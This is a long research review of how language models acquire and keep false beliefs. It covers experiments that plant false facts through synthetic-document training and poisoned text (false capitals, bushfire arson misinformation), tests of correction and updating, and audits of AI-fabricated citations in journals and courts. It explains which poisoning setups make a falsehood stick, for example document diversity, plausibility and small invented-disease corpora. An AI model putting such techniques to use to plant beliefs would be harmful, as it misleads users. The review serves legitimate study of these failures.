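The trained model tended to believe a claim more deeply if the original model had found it plausible. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by the probability that the model gave to the false option on multiple-choice questions before training, and this explained close to 60% of the variation in belief on most of their tests. Similarly, when every document began with a notice that it was meant to make a model believe something false, the model believed the egregious claims less, but the notice made little or no difference to the others.

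However, a claim can be implausible without conflicting with much other knowledge. The false baking temperature of 450°F is graded egregious, but very little in physics or history depends on the correct one. The original model found 450°F implausible because many recipes give 350°F, which is direct measurement. The inverse-cube law conflicts both with direct statements of the correct law and with everything that follows from that law. The grades mix these two sources of resistance, so the experiment shows that existing knowledge protects a model, but not how much of the protection comes from connections to other knowledge.

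In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied their diversity. Models trained only on paraphrases of one description gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as models trained on diverse documents. But the models trained on diverse documents were much more likely to use the claim when reasoning about other subjects. A belief seems to become connected to others when the training text presents it in many settings. If so, a fact from a single obituary or paper may remain isolated in the model even if it has many consequences in the world.

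### Whether more reasoning or a larger model helps

A model with all the relevant knowledge could find a contradiction by reasoning for longer. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model that reasons before it answers. They used six of the false claims and encouraged the model to question its knowledge and look for contradictions. Longer reasoning had almost no effect up to about 1,200 tokens, the most they tested. The model changed its position during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In one attempt at the baking question, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

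Pointing out a contradiction didn't help much either. When the researchers showed Llama well-known facts that conflicted with its false claim, it often answered that the matter required a nuanced understanding and kept both the facts and the claim. Showing it a detailed web search result with the true account worked far better. But false search results also swayed the original model, which had never been trained on the claims. The correction therefore came more from the model's tendency to accept sources it is shown than from what it had learned in training.

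Across several families of open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the false claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the study, was among the easiest to convince. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models generalise better from a limited amount of new text. This result challenges the view that greater ability makes a model's beliefs more coherent and therefore more accurate, because the same ability also helps the model fit a falsehood into what it already knows.

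GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is well behind the models of late 2026. In the closest follow-up so far, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used smaller models, mainly Qwen3-8B. They wanted a single model that would accept any false claim placed in a marked part of its prompt, so they trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by the claim it was about. On simple questions about new false claims, the model answered as if the claim were its own knowledge 86% of the time, compared with 9% before training. It held to the claims less consistently when a user pushed back.

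For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger also trained 25 models on one false claim each, as Slocum and colleagues had done. They then used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". These words came up for other false claims but rarely for the one a model was trained on, so each model could still recognise falsehoods in general. The training also weakened the models' ability to tell real names from invented ones, so the false claim, or the process of learning it, damaged some of their other knowledge.

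### How far indirect tests reach

Where direct tests are rare, the premise that the world tests a belief's predictions depends on the belief's connections to better-tested knowledge. The two main studies support this premise for errors that clash with an established pattern. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models favoured correct answers over equally common scattered errors, and 40,000 supporting documents never fully instilled the inverse-cube law in Llama. A lone exception to arithmetic, such as 222 + 222 = 555, resembles a scattered error, so Yudkowsky is probably right that it would be hard to maintain.

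The premise is much weaker for errors that form a consistent system and for plausible claims about particular events. Bensinger argues that a defect in one domain tends to cause defects in others. This applies to a bad method of reasoning, but the model that was wrong about Kansas showed no sign of reasoning worse about elections.

Krestnikov's results may understate how much connections help. The models were small, and half of their training text was false. The text also included nothing outside mathematics, such as bridges or bank balances, that could have exposed a false rule. Few real falsehoods belong to a complete rival system that appears in text as often as the truth, although pseudoscience and propaganda sometimes come close.

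Slocum and colleagues' model had the broad knowledge that Krestnikov's lacked, but their method did not resemble sparse measurement. They used about 20 million tokens of consistent text for each claim, whereas an obscure error in the real world may appear in one paper. A single paper might well be less likely to override a model's existing knowledge. The researchers also tested the models soon after training them on the claims, so the results don't show whether later training on accurate text would remove those claims.

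Authors, reviewers and editors usually know enough about their subject to notice an obvious error before publication, such as a tropical fish reported in the Arctic Ocean. The errors they miss tend to be plausible, such as the wrong lake in the right region. General knowledge is unlikely to help a model detect these either. This is discouraging for thinly documented fields, because correcting such an error would take another paper or someone who had been to the lake.

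## Why a false belief stays after it is learned

Suppose a second team goes to the lake, finds that the fish lives elsewhere and publishes a correction. A model that learned the wrong habitat from the first paper still has it in its weights. The error might decay gradually during further training on other subjects. Developers might correct it by training the model on the true statement. Or a user might override it by putting the true statement in the prompt, which can change the answer but not the weights.

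### A card game about capital cities

Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested decay, correction and override on open models in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. In their main experiment, they trained eight models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false sentences for each chosen country. Because any extra training can damage a model, they also trained a control version of each on the same text with the true capitals. When asked directly, the models trained on falsehoods preferred the false capital about 96% to 100% of the time.

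Tian and Rizoiu devised a game called Guess the Capital to test whether the models also acted on the false capitals. The board has the true capital, the false one and six other cities. The model never sees the board. It answers seven true-or-false questions, each about whether the country's capital is one of four named cities, and a simple program uses the answers to pick a city.

The program gives each city a code of seven zeros and ones. The third question, for instance, names the four cities whose third digit is one, so correct answers to all seven questions give the capital's code. If the answers match no code, the program picks the city with the closest one. Any two codes differ in four places, so a single wrong answer can't change the result. For the program to pick Berlin over Paris, the model's answers have to match Berlin's code on at least three of the four questions where the two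 codes differ, or on two of them with a favourable tie-break.

These are the results for four of the eight models, in percent. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Picks the false capital in the game: control | Picks the false capital in the game: false training | Picks the true capital: control | Picks the true capital: false training |
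|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

In all eight models, false training made the program pick the false capital more often, by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, and lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Accuracy fell by more than false picks rose because a mix of answers that fit Paris and answers that fit Berlin can lead the program to a third city.

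Most of the models therefore said "Berlin" but played largely as if the capital were Paris, which means they had learned a false answer rather than a false belief. Repetitive training text may be part of the reason, since Tian and Rizoiu used only five sentence templates for the small Qwen models. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Models that saw one sentence in two fixed formats often stated the fact without answering the question. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 points lower when the answer had to reach the right conclusion than when stating the fact was enough. With 24 varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

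A model can also pass a direct test and still favor the falsehood in its decisions. After training on 500 false sentences per country instead of 1,000, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the control picked the true capital and the falsely trained model picked the false one.

### Training on other subjects

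Text that has nothing to do with France does not train the model to replace Berlin with Paris, but training on it still changes weights that the belief shares with other knowledge. This may weaken or strengthen the belief.

In one of Tian and Rizoiu's studies, false beliefs got stronger after further training. The researchers took 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models that had learned false capitals and trained them on 120 geography statements about other countries. The models began their answer with the false capital on 121 of 165 prompts before this training and on 146 after it, and the number rose in all three runs. The geography statements may simply have made the models more likely to answer with a city name. In single runs with Llama and Gemma, training on fresh text that left out the affected countries had little effect. When asked for a sentence about each of 12 capitals, Llama still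 gave the false capital for 11 and Gemma for all 12.

Learning many new facts can make a model stop giving an old answer without necessarily erasing the old fact. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model 20 invented facts one after another and then tested it on the first 19. It answered only 1% of the questions correctly when they had taught every fact by repetition, compared with 46% when they had used varied examples. In a separate experiment, whether a fact survived depended mainly on how they taught the later facts, and hardly at all on how they had taught the fact itself. A fact survived ten later ones about 45% of the time when they taught those with varied examples and about 8% of the time when they taught them as repeated sentences.

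O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition. The model still gave the original sentence a much higher probability than before it had learned the fact, and in the median case 69% of the initial gain remained. Most of its wrong answers contained something from a fact it had learned later. New material seems to have blocked access to the old fact rather than erased it, although the researchers did not show that the lost answers could be recovered. If false beliefs behave the same way, one that seems gone might return when the training or the wording of a question changes.

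This kind of forgetting also affects unrelated knowledge and skills. After the model was taught 20 facts with varied examples, its average score on unrelated tests, including school mathematics and general knowledge, had fallen from 81% to 62%.

### Training on the truth

Correction works much better, at least on direct questions. After training on the true capitals, Llama and Gemma described all 12 correctly. The correction also lasted without reinforcement. After the models went through 512,000 tokens of text that never mentioned the affected countries, neither gave a false capital on any of 48 factual questions.

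In one study, Tian and Rizoiu trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models on text that had a false sentence in place of every true one about 11 countries, then trained them on the true sentences for just as long. The corrected models preferred the true capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. But in the game they picked it on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that received the same correction but had never seen the false sentences picked it on 88.4% of boards.

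Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the fact but not the decisions that rely on it. That is true of these models, but it doesn't mean the false capitals survived. Before the correction, the same models had picked the true capital on 81% to 94% of boards. Afterwards they picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, when random picks would have given about 100. They answered "true" to about half of the questions, whether or not that was the right answer. Learning and then unlearning a falsehood seems to have damaged the models' ability to answer this kind of question.

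A milder version of the study, in which Tian and Rizoiu added false sentences but kept the true ones, gives better evidence that a trace of the falsehood remains. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of direct comparisons and picked it on 82.7% of boards, down from 88.8%. But they preferred it much less strongly than corrected models with no false training did. When told to use the false capital, models that had once learned it picked it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the others.

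Each study used one small model and three runs. Corrected Llama and Gemma models did badly on decisions even when they had never seen a false capital, so their results don't show whether the earlier falsehoods contributed.

### The arson story

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said they had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained one set of small Qwen models on misleading passages from the posts, another on corrected versions, and a third on neutral text. The misleading passages made up less than 2% of the training text.

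They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the misleading posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected text and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answered prompts that didn't mention arson. The models trained on corrected text hadn't first learned from the misleading posts, so their result doesn't show how well correction works once a model has learned the story.

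Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number of arrests as 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133. To test the number and the legal description separately, the researchers wrote passages that combined either 183 or the correct number, 24, with either "arrests for arson" or a correct description of the charges. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to the arson claim in 58% of answers when they gave 24 and in 67% when they gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but described the charges correctly never led to it.

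Models trained on the misleading posts repeated the false number less often as training went on, but they kept giving wrong answers. A quarter of the way through training, 22 of their 48 replies about how many people had been charged gave the figure as 183. By the end only 3 did, but many of the models had switched to 133. The researchers checked each reply against thresholds of 50 and 100, both well above the true figure of 24, and the number of wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 over the same period. A test that searched only for "183" would have made the problem look nearly solved. Wrong results also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68, so the misleading posts can't be the whole cause of the increase.

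### A true statement in the prompt

The quickest remedy is to override the false belief by putting the correct information in the prompt. When Tian and Rizoiu's prompts explained the difference between arson charges and other legal action, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on the misleading posts contained a claim of arson arrests, although three still gave a wrong number of charges. In a small trial with one corrected model, stating the true capital raised correct picks in the game from 43 to 55 out of 55, while an irrelevant fact raised them only to 44.

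It doesn't always work. In another experiment, the researchers removed the true sentences and trained the models only on the false answers. The models then gave the false capital on all 55 prompts, including 11 that stated the true capital.

An override also lasts only as long as the statement stays in the prompt. This works for a company that can attach the right document to every question. In the example of the fish in the wrong lake, the user would have to have read the second paper and think to include it, but someone who asks a chatbot where the fish lives has probably read neither paper.

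### How people drop refuted ideas

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, argued that the models available in early 2025 had no regular way to discard refuted ideas, while people and sciences do. He described discarding ideas as part of a cycle in which humans generate ideas, select the good ones and accumulate them over generations. In practice, false references can stay in the scientific literature for years, but science does have a lasting store of knowledge that people revise.

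*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, March 2026) argues that a model can't replace real updates to its weights by learning to imitate someone who keeps learning. A reinforcement-learning program, for example, changes its own weights over millions of steps. To imitate it, a model with fixed weights would have to reproduce all the effects of those changes using only its temporary internal activity.

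Since then, one developer has built a deletion routine that works outside the weights. In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a preview of "dreaming" for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks and keep notes between sessions. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, Claude reads an agent's notes and the records of its past sessions, then writes a new set of notes in which the latest value replaces any stale or contradicted entry. This is fairly close to what Byrnes found missing, so the criticism no longer applies to every deployed system.

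But dreaming changes only the notes, and it can correct an error only if something in the sessions contradicted it. Even then, the latest value may be the wrong one. If an agent never works on the fish again, dreaming has no new evidence with which to correct the error.

### Updating the weights

Most models change only when their developers update or replace them. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reports on a 2026 paper in which Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik criticise this dependence on engineers and call for systems that keep learning as animals do. However, *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives a practical reason to leave released weights alone. It argues that the main drawback of an update is the loss of certification rather than the computing time, because every benchmark result, safety review and integration test applies to one particular set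 of weights.

Updating a model can also break its other knowledge. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four models on altered facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, and then asked about facts up to five links away in a network built from Wikipedia. Of about 139,000 answers that were right before an update, roughly 36% were wrong afterwards. Facts involving widely mentioned places and things were the most vulnerable. Rehearsing a small set of popular facts during the update reduced the damage. All the updates were false, and a true correction that fits the model's other knowledge may do less harm.

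*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods of teaching Qwen3-8B true updates, using facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and others that had stayed the same. Training the model to stay close to its own previous version taught it the changes poorly and still lowered its score on the stable facts from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights worked best on the changed facts, but it reached only 0.24 on them and also lowered the score on stable facts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, was the best way to update the weights, with an average gain of 1.6 points on the changed facts.

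These results come from small models. Researchers at the leading companies have been more optimistic, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's Sholto Douglas as predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that models able to keep learning in their weights may be closer than most people assume. In November, a team led by Jiajun Fan had a 27-billion-parameter model study its own graded answers to mathematics problems and edit its weights. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that the model weakened an internal pattern linked to running out of space before finishing an answer, and scored 6.6 points higher on 490 new problems. The model used grades to find and repair a fault in how it solves problems, but there is usually no grade to help it find an obscure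 false fact.

Better methods of updating would therefore solve only part of the problem. The Wikipedia experiment used a list of facts that someone had already revised. Training a new model from scratch doesn't guarantee a correction either, because the new training text probably also includes the first paper about the fish, and the model has to learn from the second paper which of the two to trust.

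### Injected errors and natural ones

In nearly all these experiments, researchers injected errors deliberately, which let them compare a model that had the error with an otherwise identical one. Natural errors usually form during pretraining, before a developer turns the model into an assistant. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) shows that this order matters. When the researchers trained finished assistants on invented documents, a common method that Slocum and colleagues also used, the models began to treat unrelated fictional things as real. One model's average estimate of the probability that Harry Potter is a real person rose from 1% to 55%.

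Nutter and colleagues then trained the original pretrained model on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to the assistant. The models still accepted the intended claims, but the same model's figure for Harry Potter was only 25%. The result was also closer to that of a model trained on the documents before post-training, which is when a model would learn a natural error. Experiments on finished assistants may therefore overstate how gullible a false belief makes a model in general.

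Tian and Rizoiu's main correction study largely avoids this problem because it used a pretrained model, but its false training was far more concentrated than a model would normally encounter. The damage to the card game followed two complete reversals of the same 11 facts, and a single correction about an obscure habitat seems unlikely to cause similar damage. The results on decay probably apply more widely, since unrelated text is no more likely to correct an error learned from the only paper on a fish than one planted by a researcher. But an error learned from one paper may be easier to lose by accident.

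## Fabricated citations: cheap to check, rarely checked

Thousands of invented references appear in published papers because authors, reviewers and editors seldom check whether the cited work exists. A search for the title usually settles this within a minute, whereas finding out where an obscure fish lives requires a trip to the lake. False records can therefore last even where checking is easy.

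Finding a cited paper proves that the reference is real, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is fake. The title may contain a typing error, or the work may be an old report that no database lists.

### Counting the excess

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles, and from three sites where researchers post papers before peer review: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). A program looked for each title in two large databases and matched 95.1% of them. The researchers then removed non-academic sources and corrected titles the software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched for these on Google Scholar.

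Many of the references that Zhao and colleagues couldn't find were probably real. Papers from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also had unmatched references, at a fairly stable rate, mostly because of formatting problems or works missing from the main databases. The researchers therefore count only the increase since then as invented. If 10 references in every thousand were unmatched in 2022 and 14 in 2025, they would attribute 10 of the 14 to ordinary matching failures and estimate that 4 were invented, though nobody could tell which 4.

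| Archive | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimate that the four archives received 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming these trends continued to the end of the year. Most of the affected papers contained only a few, among many real ones.

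This method relies on the ordinary error rate staying constant. If authors now cite more works that databases miss, part of the increase doesn't come from fabricated citations. But AI is very likely the main cause, since the increase followed the spread of chatbots and was larger in fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing.

A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University counted individual references instead. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a review of the available tools. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

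The two audits found the same trend but different rates. The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means one invented reference for every seven papers. Topaz's figures for 2025 imply roughly one for every 320. Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which left out more than a fifth of all references and probably a larger share of the invented ones. The true rate in biomedicine is probably between the two estimates.

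In November, Topaz's team published a second audit, of 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing. *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that the share of papers with a suspicious reference rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 per 10,000 in early 2026. Two experts checked 400 of the suspicious references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious.

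Smaller studies have relied more on checking by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading computational linguistics conferences. Software flagged 2,950 papers, but manual searches confirmed an invented reference in only 295, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, 3.7% of papers had an invented reference.

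In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) did the same for computing education. Of 464 suspicious references in papers published since 2021, they confirmed that 30 were fabricated, all in papers from 2025 or 2026. The number of fabricated references in papers at the field's Technical Symposium rose from 3 to 17 in a year. More than half of the 30 combined a real title with false details, usually the wrong authors. Zhao and colleagues' program would probably have accepted these, because it compares only titles.

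### Moderators, reviewers and editors

Zhao and colleagues also had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. Invented references were much more common in these than in accepted papers, reaching a rate of 2.2% by August 2025. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past moderation. The moderators don't systematically audit reference lists, so they probably stopped many of the others by rejecting weak papers for different reasons.

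Peer review caught an even smaller share. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Journals in the top tenth by impact had noticeably fewer of them and those in the bottom tenth had more, but impact made no consistent difference among the rest.

Sakai and colleagues blame the reviewers' workload. Reviewers read many papers on unfamiliar topics under strict deadlines, and usually only someone who knows the cited work would notice a fake among forty real references. Software can help with the worst cases. Sakai and colleagues' program flagged at least four references in 77 papers, and 59 of those papers contained an invented one. But investigating only those 77 would have found just a fifth of the 295 papers with invented references.

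Editors, like authors, can cite papers that don't exist. In Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*, Brendan Cantwell of Michigan State University and John Skrentny of the University of California, San Diego, say they did not write papers that an editorial credited to them. They could recognise the fakes at once, but neither was involved in reviewing the editorial.

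Occasionally an alert reaches someone who can spot a fabricated citation. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill) describes how Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a paper already published in a dental journal had cited his work. Cabanac, who studies fabricated papers, didn't recognise the reference, though its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

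### Whose names appear

Models fabricate more references on subjects with less literature. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an experiment in which Linardon and others asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for references on mental health. The model fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% of those on less well-known conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

Zhao and colleagues found that the names in invented references were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any known researcher, so many of the names are invented too. When a name did match, it tended to belong to someone prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. Denny and colleagues give an example from their own field, in which a fake entry credits a real paper on AI-generated code to three well-known scholars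 who didn't write it.

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), models had to produce references on 50 computer science topics from memory, and all of them got the authors wrong more often than the title, year or any other part. This fits the idea that models fill gaps in thinly documented areas with material from well-documented ones. A model can fairly easily guess a plausible title from the topic, but an author's name is arbitrary, so a model that hasn't learned it can only fall back on names that often appear near the subject.

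Another possible explanation is that newcomers favour famous names with or without a chatbot, since the people who cite invented papers have published much less than their peers. The real references in the same papers also lean towards prominent authors, which either explanation would predict. But models show the preference even when no human chooses the references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o produced 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Only 40% to 50% of them existed, and about 90% of those were among the most cited tenth of papers in their field.

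So gap-filling is probably at least part of the cause. It also makes the gap harder to see. A student who asks about a neglected disorder would learn from a list of only two papers that little research exists, but gets a full list with familiar names instead.

### Courts

A lawyer has a much stronger reason to check an opponent's citations than a peer reviewer has to check an author's, because exposing a fake precedent damages the opponent's case. In a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief didn't exist. The lawyer who filed the brief had run it through three rounds of AI review without looking up the citations, and then filed two more documents with false ones. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client in February. In October the judge awarded $38,877.59 in fees and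 costs to the attorney who had reported the fakes.

Other penalties have varied widely. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that an Oregon lawyer was ordered to pay $109,700, possibly a record. A New York lawyer who claimed to cross-check every citation had to pay $2,500. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), the court replied that a manual check "would have instantly shown that each citation was fake or inaccurate".

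Citations can go unchecked even when an opponent has an interest in checking them. The Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) describes a California couple's court fight over a Labrador called Kyra. One lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm didn't notice, cited them in its own filings and put them into a draft order, which a judge signed.

Judges have also cited fabricated cases. In October a federal appeals court took a Mississippi case away from a judge whose order, drafted with AI, cited a nonexistent decision and named fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) adds that an Oklahoma judge has admitted issuing an order that cited two invented cases, after using ChatGPT for research.

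The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 on 23 November. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. But according to its own description, his database covers only legal decisions that deal with fake citations, and the legal scholar Eugene Volokh suspects that thousands more escape notice.

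Nobody knows what share of court filings contain invented cases, so we can't tell whether the rate is lower in courts than in journals. The consequences differ more clearly. A lawyer caught citing an invented case may have to pay for the time others spent on it, while most invented references in journals have led to no penalty for their authors.

The trends also differ, since the court figures fell during 2026 while Topaz's two audits found increases up to the start of the year. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools. Sanctions may not explain it, because courts had been fining lawyers for years while the cases multiplied. Journals may lag behind the courts because many papers published in early 2026 were written months earlier with older models.

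Checking a legal citation can also be expensive for people outside large firms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from briefs and asked AI models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4% of the errors, but judging from its overall score, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It needed an average of 15 steps per excerpt. The task was difficult partly because many court decisions are available only in commercial databases, which people who represent themselves often can't afford.

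### A paper that exists only in reference lists

In December 2025 the education researcher and journal editor Ben Williamson received a submission that cited a 2021 article by Williamson called "Education governance and datafication". In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) confirms that he had worked on all three topics in the title and published in the journal named, but had never written the article. A web search found another nonexistent version with the same title, a different year and journal, and Nelli Piattoeva, a real co-author of Williamson's, as second author.

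By then the title had its own Google Scholar entry. Tay reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that the entry had 43 citations. Google Scholar creates such entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. As Information Matters explains, anyone who searches for the title then finds apparent confirmation that the paper exists. Such references predate chatbots, but Zhao and colleagues found that their number has grown steeply since 2024.

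The same problem weakens Zhao and colleagues' audit. They accept a reference as valid if Google Scholar shows consistent evidence that several papers have cited a work with that title. A fake with 43 citations could pass this test, so they are most likely to miss the fabricated references that have been cited most.

Models probably composed the phantom reference repeatedly from the same real names, journals and keywords. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of the phantom article. That study drew on 137 papers and found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases. If authors had mostly copied the reference from each other, we would expect many more identical entries. Models can also repeat their own inventions. When Alkaissi and McFarlane asked ChatGPT a second time for medical references in 2023, it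 returned the same invented titles with different years.

The 43 citations are therefore poor evidence, whether they were copied from one source or generated separately by models with similar tendencies. A reader who sees the article cited in 43 papers will probably assume that at least one of their authors has read it.

Zhao and colleagues worry that future models will learn these references from the open-access papers in their training text. The training loss would encourage this, because a model that predicts the phantom article's title correctly has a lower loss on each paper that cites it. The article now appears in more than one paper, and may appear in more than many real articles do, so models are tested on this belief fairly often, and the text nearly always supports the falsehood. It is still unclear whether any model has learned a particular fake this way, since a model might invent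 the title without having read it.

For an experiment in Sweden, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented a disease called bixonimania and in early 2024 published two blog posts and two preprints about it, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Chatbots later described the disease as real. Four documents seems very few compared with the 40,000 that Slocum and colleagues used to train each false claim into a model, but no other text mentioned bixonimania, so nothing contradicted them. The chatbots may also have found the documents through a web search, in which case their weights needn't have contained any information about the disease.

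### New rules and new models

Archives and publishers became stricter in 2026. Denny and colleagues report that arXiv proposed long bans for authors who submit fabricated references, and that some computing education venues now reject such papers without review. The Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher in the field, warns that it may retract papers with AI-related integrity problems. One journal forbids authors to resubmit such papers.

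Courts and bar associations are also moving toward requiring citation checks. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a State Bar of California proposal to make lawyers verify that the authorities they cite exist, and a similar proposal in Texas.

No audit has yet measured what the publishers' rules achieve. Zhao and colleagues' data end in 2025 and Topaz's in early 2026, before most of the new rules could have had much effect. A ban also works only if somebody finds the fake, and detection has changed little. Denny and colleagues think reviewers can't be expected to check every reference. They would leave most of the checking to authors, with software to flag suspicious entries. But the software depends on databases that contain errors. Among the references Denny and colleagues classified by hand, the most common problem was that the reference was correct in the printed paper but the publisher's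 record differed from it.

The models themselves have changed more. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises a test of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Researchers gave them the prompts that had exposed 50 well-known faults in earlier models. The newest models never or almost never cited nonexistent sources. The improvement came late and unevenly. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented references more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

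Better models don't remove the fabricated references already in print, and Topaz points out that many people still use older models. Still, the improvement suggests that developers can largely eliminate a type of error once they can test for it automatically, even when the subjects are obscure. A program can look up a reference to a paper on a rare fish as easily as one to a famous paper on cancer.

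The program can't tell whether the paper supports the claim. Zhao and colleagues believe that citing a real paper for something it doesn't say is more common than citing an invented one, and much harder to detect. The same problem is getting more attention in court. In *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, Keckley (2026) reports that a legal scholar is warning about the other risks of AI in litigation, even as the number of cases with AI errors falls. To find a misused source, someone has to read it, and an obscure paper may have only a few readers who know the subject well enough to notice.

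## Accurate prediction with a wrong model underneath

Frequent measurement doesn't always correct false beliefs. Looking up citations more often, for example, won't show whether the papers support the claims. Similarly, a learner can make millions of accurate predictions about a subject without forming an accurate world model of it. Researchers have trained models that predict routes, games and orbits almost perfectly but still fail tests of whether they have the right map, board or physical law.

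### How two models can fit the same observations

Observations underdetermine a model when a rival model fits them equally well but makes different predictions about something nobody has observed yet. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophy paper, describes two hypothetical neural networks that predict where Mars appears in the sky. One fits curves to the planet's longitude and latitude over time. The other calculates where Earth and Mars are on their orbits, and then the direction from Earth to Mars. As long as both fit well, more observations of Mars's position in the sky won't show which network has the better model. Measuring the distance to Mars would, because the first network has no way to predict it.

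If a false model gives every observed token the same probability as the true model does, the two have the same loss, no matter how many tokens there are. Many measurements of one kind can therefore fail to reveal that a model is false, though a few of another kind might reveal it.

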